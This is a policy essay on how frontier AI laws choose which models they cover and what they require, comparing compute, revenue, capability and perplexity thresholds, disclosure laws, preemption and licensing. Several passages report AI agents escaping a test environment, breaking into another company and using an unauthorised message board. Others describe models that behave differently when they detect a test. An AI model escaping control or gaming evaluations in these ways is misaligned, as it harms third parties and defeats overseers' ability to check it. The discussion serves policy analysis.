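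A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, so this model's developer has extra duties in Europe. The developer has no extra duties under California's frontier AI law, whose threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same as in S. 2938.

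Many developers now build models as a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. The formula counts only these active parameters. A model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so it falls below both thresholds, although it was trained on twice as much text. Companies use this design because it gets more capability out of each operation, not to avoid the rules.

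Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer knows in advance how much compute it will use and would struggle to hide a large training run. They also exempt almost all other developers. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which is more than universities and most start-ups can afford. A developer near the threshold can still avoid the rule by stopping just short of it, or by training parts of a system separately and counting each part as its own model.

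### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model two years later with a ninth of the compute, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European line. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP, the American line, would take 10^25, the European line, after about two years and one month.

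Published estimates of how fast efficiency grows vary a lot, and tripling each year is near the middle. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year.

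| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed two years later to match the 3.6 × 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 1.3 × 10^24 |

If efficiency improves at the slower estimated rate, the European compute threshold would still barely cover an equally capable model after two years. At the faster rate, a developer could by then build one with about an eighth of the compute that triggers the rule. Both estimates predate AI taking over much of the research, so the current rate could be higher. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks efficiency gains make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in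 AI research.

As the largest training runs keep growing, more and more models cross any fixed threshold for training compute, including many that are no longer near the frontier. A legislature can raise the threshold to cover fewer models, but the rule then exempts models with greater capabilities than it did before.

### What training compute leaves out

The formula works well for first-stage training but poorly for later stages. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the few that succeed. Generating takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, the total is 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter for each token kept. A developer who counts only the learning step reports less than a quarter of the total.

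Some valuable further training uses very little compute. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples of 10,000 tokens each takes 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in its original training. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, which here would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

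Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer. A model with 50 billion active parameters spends about 10^11 operations on each token it writes, so a million tokens of reasoning take 10^17 operations. That is roughly a ninety-millionth of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP used to train it, and none of it counts towards the threshold. A legislature could also limit the compute used to run a model, but that total would mostly reflect how many customers a company has, so a weak but popular chatbot would exceed the limit while one very capable agent might not.

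Distillation creates the largest gap, because the student model's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. New York legislators tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This helps when a developer distills its own model, but it is harder to apply when a developer secretly distills a competitor's, because the regulator has to find out where the training data came from.

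### Revenue and spending

A test based on company size avoids these technical problems. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Accountants can check these figures, and cheaper training does not make the thresholds obsolete.

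A revenue test alone would miss a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing, which is a good reason to include spending as an alternative. Neither test covers a small team that distils a strong model, or a foreign developer that gives its weights away and publishes no accounts. A technology group could also avoid a revenue test by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales, or by recording AI income as advertising or cloud revenue. California's law addresses the use of subsidiaries by counting the revenue of affiliated companies towards its $500 million threshold.

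Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would regulate AI companies according to their value. Those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own fraud detector would need a charter. The value of a private company is also partly guesswork between funding rounds.

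A company's size is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford to comply with a rule, but a poor guide to how dangerous its AI systems are. Size works best as a way to exempt small firms from a rule that uses some other test to decide which systems it covers.

### Measured capability

Regulators worry about what a model can do, so the most direct way to decide which models a rule covers is to test their capabilities. A capability test would cover an efficient model, a distilled copy or a model that someone improved with 1,000 examples, regardless of who made it or how much compute they used. But regulators cannot use the test to decide who may begin a training run, because the model does not exist yet.

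The result also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. A developer that wants a low score can give the model poor tools or too little time, or train it to refuse the tasks in the test. Even if the developer is honest, the result may be distorted if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. A test written for one generation of models is often too easy for the next.

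Companies' own attempts show how hard it is to write a capability threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety policy. One indicator for that level is that progress between model generations runs at five times the earlier pace for several months. By the post's estimate, about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI reached the threshold. The policy does not define what counts as an improvement between generations or how long "several months" is, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has reached the threshold.

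The post instead proposes that developers halt when METR's measure of task length passes two months. An independent body would do the evaluation, which would be a clear improvement. But two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and METR's tasks are only reliable up to 16 hours. Before anyone could apply this threshold, someone would have to build tests about twenty times longer and try them out on people, who would need two months for each task.

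### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposal tries to avoid this problem by using a measure that does not need new tasks for each generation. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

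Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.20, which average about 0.7, so the perplexity is e^0.7, or about 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Predicting text well can require much understanding. For example, working out what a program does helps to predict its next line. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that most hard-to-foresee abilities come from getting better at predicting text during first-stage training, and that later training mainly draws them out. He published the company's scores, which are average losses on text the models had not trained on, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's upgrade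 to a model at about 0.76 brought the ability to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

The score would appeal to a regulator mainly because it reflects efficiency as well as compute. If researchers find a better training method, the loss falls even when the compute stays the same. The developer can also watch the loss during a run and stop at an agreed value, which it cannot do with a test designed for finished models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor their models, though he did not set a first limit or a date.

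### Objections to perplexity

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The most serious is that perplexity doesn't reflect advances made after first-stage training. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's own scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A threshold set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 could have missed the progress made between the two models.

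In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that about 52% of the progress in the best open-weight (downloadable) models did not depend on lower perplexity (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a linear model that uses perplexity and release date to predict a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models over the same period.

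A perplexity threshold would therefore go out of date too, though more slowly than capabilities advance overall. Ivanov warns that his result may not apply to closed frontier models, especially if a limit on perplexity pushed companies to focus entirely on later training. A regulator's threshold would create that incentive, so the true share could well be higher than 52%.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the text equally well, but their perplexities are 2.2 and 2.7. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects for this by dividing each model's total loss by the same token count. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests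 reporting bits per byte, which is about 0.29 for both models in this example. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models, at a loss of 0.819, because it used the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test data.

The choice of test data matters less than critics feared. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so testing them on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov got much the same results with web text, code and a mixture of other material, although results from individual datasets agreed less closely.

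Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable even in principle. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. That removes a sixth of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.4, but more than a third if it is 0.6. Equal reductions in loss may therefore reflect very unequal gains in capability, so regulators could not safely space a series of thresholds evenly.

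Pachocki accepts that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. thezvi doubts that the lower score caused the breakthrough in mathematics, since many things about the models improved at once. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives a mathematical proof that perplexity can be a poor guide for choosing between models. The proof shows that particular misleading sequences exist, so it is a weaker objection to perplexity averaged over a large body of ordinary text. It is still a reason not to treat the score as a measure of intelligence.

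Gaming would become a problem once the score had legal force, though Pachocki does not list it among the weaknesses. Developers normally want a low loss, but a threshold would give them a reason to report a high one. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would spot that trick, but subtler ones exist. For example, a developer could leave most code out of first-stage training, measure the loss and then add the code.

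Perplexity would be a useful addition to the compute test, mainly because it reflects more efficient training. But it would be a bad replacement for capability tests because, like a simple count of first-stage compute, it misses later training. OpenAI seems to agree, at least in part, since *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company's two leaders wrote a week later, recommends perplexity "alongside other evaluations".

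### Combined tests, and who may change them

A law's coverage depends on how it combines its tests as well as which tests it uses. Anthropic's framework joins them with "and", so it covers only developers that meet both. If "very large" meant 10^26 FLOP, a company with $10 billion in revenue could train the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model without being covered. Joining the tests with "or" would close that gap but cover more harmless models, because one poorly chosen test is then enough to include them.

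The European Union uses training compute as a first filter for identifying models that pose systemic risk. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. This handles efficient and distilled models better than a compute threshold alone. However, companies can lobby over these decisions, and the Commission needs enough expert staff to notice dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

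The thresholds also need to be kept up to date. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Congress would have to pass another law to change a figure in a federal statute. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would give more freedom to an agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Center could require companies to stay within limits on either the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If efficiency triples each year, it grows about fivefold in that time,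 so even a well-chosen compute figure would be badly out of date when it took effect.

Legislators could avoid constant amendments by setting the threshold relative to the most advanced models, for instance at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would keep the number of covered models small, and it suits rules about unfamiliar new abilities. It works much less well for rules about biological weapons, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous after better models overtake it, and by then many more developers can build one.

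## Disclosure and audit duties for developers

The lightest development rules let a company train and release the models it wants if it publishes its safety plans, reports serious incidents and, in some places, lets outsiders check its work. The first American law of this kind, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

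### One developer under California's law

A San Francisco company that earned $2 billion last year and has just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be above both of SB 53's thresholds, so all the law's duties would apply to it. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official text.

SB 53 first requires the company to write a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and publish it on its website. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then adds, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, but the company must follow the framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons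 within 30 days. SB 53 allows changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause.

Next the company assesses the model for catastrophic risks, the only kind SB 53 deals with. These are single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Every three months, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule without the office's consent.

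The company must publish a model report by the day it offers the model to customers. The report must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. The system cards that most large developers already publish can serve as this report. The company can remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally.

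If a model gets out of a test and breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 in the best-known AI incident of the year, the developer would probably not have to report it under California's law, the main American law on AI incidents. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but $5 million in repairs would be far below the $1 billion threshold. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that the July agents fit this description, since they slipped out of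 their test environment and used an unauthorised message board. The developer's lawyers would disagree, and the developer makes the first decision about whether to file.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A company's framework has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the company could use very few.

That makes employees an important check. The company may not punish a safety employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. An employee who sues over a dismissal only has to show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses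 it. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who works on training speed and notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

If the company fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every four and a half hours. The same penalty applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

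### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act has much larger fines and a regulator that can examine models itself. Developers who put general-purpose models on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information about their models to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

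These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in San Francisco, 3% would be $60 million.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, report on each covered model to the Commission's AI Office, and in most cases let independent outsiders evaluate the model. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for certain other serious harms. Signing gives developers a recognised way to show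 compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has the same legal duties but has to show in its own way that it meets them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 ("New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models", Mondaq, April 2026). The final version is close to California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

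The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026. It differs from the other two state laws mainly in requiring independent audits, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California also has two 2026 laws on outside checks, SB 813 on private organisations that verify AI systems and AB 1405 on registering AI auditors. These laws are useful because an audit requirement achieves little if nobody knows which auditors are qualified.

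### Two kinds of audit

The most detailed plan for audits is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill (H.R. 9925) that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, a large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

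Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire an independent verification organisation. This private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the organisation another seven to say whether that was enough.

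The difference between these audits matters because a company with a weak policy can easily pass a compliance audit. Judging whether the policy is adequate is more useful, but it requires a standard. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion, and brings $3 billion in benefits. It passes, even if the developer could halve the risk with a $100 million safeguard. That safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent under Hand's test. Congress could fix this by requiring every precaution that is worth its cost.

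Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them. Under the bill, a verification organisation could lose its licence if it approved a model whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the organisation only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the job without this protection, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But it leaves licensing officials mainly responsible for keeping auditors honest.

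The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of its agents. But the bill has no section on whistleblowers. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the rules to smaller developers when dangerous models become cheaper to train.

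| Law or bill | Developers covered | Incident reports | Outside audit | Status and maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Those with general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties for systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code | In most cases, under the Code's safety chapter | Enforceable since August 2026; 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
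| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No | In force since January 2026; $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No | Takes effect January 2027; $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Passed the legislature in spring 2026 |
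| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties for large and very large developers | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | Yearly for large developers; also at least six-monthly for the largest | Introduced July 2026; $1 million per violation per day |

### The fight over preemption

The hardest dispute in Washington is over preemption, whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt at preemption through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

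President Trump then tried an executive order, which he signed on 11 December 2025. It directed White House officials to recommend legislation that would override state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy, as reported in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

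The White House also pressured individual legislatures. Utah's HB 286, from the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). White House opposition can stop a state bill, but it evidently did not ruin Fiefia with Republican voters, who in June backed him by 69.5% to 30.5% in a primary against a sitting state senator.

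Obernolte and Trahan first tried to reach a compromise with the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft they released in June. It combined disclosure duties and audits every six months with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the freeze could override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the freeze.

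The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, has narrower preemption. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors say they narrowed this part after seven weeks of feedback, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. But the sponsors also removed the three-year limit, so preemption in these areas would be permanent. The word "new" could be disputed in court, because California might argue that SB 53, which is already in force, imposes nothing new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas.

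Supporters of preemption want one national rulebook. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a good argument about AI law in general but a weak one about frontier laws, which are very similar from state to state and put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California can also avoid some duplication without preemption, because its emergency office can let developers meet SB 53's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

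OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would preserve current protections but stop states from improving on them. All three states passed their laws before Congress acted, and preemption would prevent states from leading in this way again. Only Congress could then update the rules, which is a serious drawback because it has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

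In November, Trahan reworked her FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Judges would have to decide what counts as stricter, which is not always obvious. For instance, a state that gives developers 15 days to report any loss of control is stricter on scope but laxer on timing than a state that gives them 72 hours but counts only cases with injuries.

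### Congress after the elections

Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate from January 2027. Congress is now much less likely to pass a law that overrides state laws and puts little in their place. Trahan is also less dependent on Obernolte to get a bill through the House.

Democrats would need four Republican votes to pass a bill in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. In June the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), although the Accord that Trump signed in September said it may make sense to turn its steps into law. A Republican who supported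 the FRONTIER Act to get a single national standard has less reason to support a version that lets stricter state laws stand.

The outgoing Congress could still act before it ends in early January, after which any bill that has not passed will have to be reintroduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in September Obernolte hoped to combine the FRONTIER Act with 11 other AI bills for a floor vote in December. At the December debate that Keith covered, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

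States may move sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. If more states pass frontier AI laws and these start to differ, companies will want a federal law more, which may give Democrats some leverage over Republicans who listen to those companies.

### Costs and results so far

For the largest developers, the direct costs of disclosure are probably small. In SB 53, the California legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly adds deadlines, reports and legal review. Suppose compliance takes 20 full-time employees at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's large tier spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so compliance would cost 1.8% of that, compared with 0.18% for the smallest company in the very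 large tier. The headcount is only an assumption, and outside audits would add to the cost, but even several times these amounts would not drive such a company out of the market.

Disclosure duties may also lead companies to write vaguer policies. Under SB 53 a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to take out specific promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a report on the model. Future frameworks may contain fewer specific promises for critics to check, unless a regulator sets minimum standards for frameworks, as the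 FRONTIER Act would require.

The public has learned little from the mandatory incident reports. California keeps them confidential, and its first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymous and aggregated information. The public learned about the summer's break-ins from company announcements, METR's investigation and journalists' questions.

### Whether disclosure makes models safer

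The main objection to disclosure laws is that publishing a plan does not make a model safe. Under SB 53, a developer in California could find that its model helps novices make pathogens, publish a summary of that finding and release the model without penalty, if its framework allowed this. The law would penalise the developer for hiding the danger.

Supporters reply that legislators need to know what developers are doing before writing stricter rules. They have a point, since nobody could have written a sensible rule on isolating test environments without knowing how the July agents escaped. But the information has to reach someone who can use it. California's confidential summaries go to an office that mostly handles earthquakes, fires and floods, and unless it hires AI experts, it may struggle to tell a good risk assessment from a bad one. The Commission's AI Office is better placed because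 it has technical staff and can test models itself.

Learning through disclosure is also slow. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its first public summary is due a year later. If the legislature acted on that summary in 2027, a stricter law would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, developers would need far less compute to match a model from early 2026. Requiring disclosure first and regulating later is sensible if dangerous capabilities take many years to arrive, but risky if they arrive in two or three.

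Having to describe a risk to a regulator in writing gives a company a reason to fix it first. But a developer might report a danger in full and still go ahead, and SB 53 gives California no power to stop it.

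## Government approval before training, internal use or release

To stop such a developer, California would need an approval regime, in which a developer must wait for permission before it takes the next step. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, describe approval regulation as combining a required minimum of experiments on a product with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines this way. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train, use or release a frontier model. China requires something close to a licence before a developer releases a chatbot to the public.

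### One application, from filing to withdrawal

Suppose a developer has trained a model with far more biological knowledge than its last one and wants to sell access to it. The developer files an application that describes the model, its training compute, the expected customers and the safeguards. The regulator checks whether the law covers the model and whether the application is complete.

The developer also has to submit evidence of safety. It can argue that the model could not give a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen, or that the model could but its safeguards would block the request. To support the first claim, the developer must test a version without safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. To support the second, it hires people to try to break the safeguards and reports how many succeeded and how long they took.

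Independent testers then repeat the most important tests and add their own. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei would accept as testers either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. His tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay would require developers to publish their findings and answer to an agency that can act on them.

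Under this option, the regulator decides whether a developer can proceed, and the law has to specify how much risk is acceptable and what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will approve models that nobody has examined, but if it counts as refusal, the agency will hold up the whole industry.

Approval usually comes with conditions. In this case the developer may offer the advanced biology functions only to laboratories it has vetted, must watch for misuse, and may not publish the weights. It must also reapply if further training raises the model's biology scores by more than a set amount. This condition stops the licence from quickly going out of date, but it could also bring the regulator a great many applications.

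Suppose that three months after a model's release, someone finds a reliable way around its safeguards. The regulator suspends the licence and the developer switches off access. Every hospital and software firm that built a product on the model loses access the same day, so a regulator will hesitate to suspend a licence over a moderate risk.

### What aircraft and medicine regulators can rely on

Amodei thinks regulators should treat frontier models like cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. His template is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The stakes are comparable, but testing a frontier model is less like testing a car, an aircraft or a drug.

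Engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail, such as metal fatigue, icing and the loss of an engine. The FAA expects manufacturers to show that a failure that would destroy a large airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Since nobody can fly a billion hours of tests, manufacturers test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole aircraft. This works because metal fatigues in the laboratory much as it does in the air. Even this system can fail when a danger is new. The FAA left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing and approved the aircraft without fully understanding one of its flight-control functions, and 346 people died in two crashes.

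Medicine is a closer comparison, because regulators often approve drugs based on trials, without knowing exactly how the drugs work. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them dies from it, regulators can be 95% confident that the true death rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of patients.) This reasoning assumes that future patients resemble those in the trial, and it helps that a drug cannot detect a trial and act differently during it.

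The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent. If it completes 10,000 test runs without trying to break out, the true rate of attempts could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 300 attempts a day at a million runs a day. Anthropic's review of its own records, which found three hacked organisations in 141,000 runs, suggests that such rates are realistic. If each break-in came from a single run, an examiner who did 10,000 similar runs would have had about an 81% chance of seeing none.

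Extra tests are easier to run on a model than on patients, but they do not help if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would proceed dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

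They are right that passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe, but failing one is much stronger evidence that it is dangerous. If a model helps novices make a pathogen in a test, it can do so outside the test. A regulator could therefore refuse to license models that fail without describing the others as safe. The public and the company's lawyers would probably still treat a licence as a certificate of safety. Amodei says, in a passage that thezvi quotes and agrees with, that following AI legislation should not protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care.

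A stricter regulator could require developers to prove that a model will never escape control. No developer could do this with current methods, so the licensing law would amount to a ban that legislators had not voted for.

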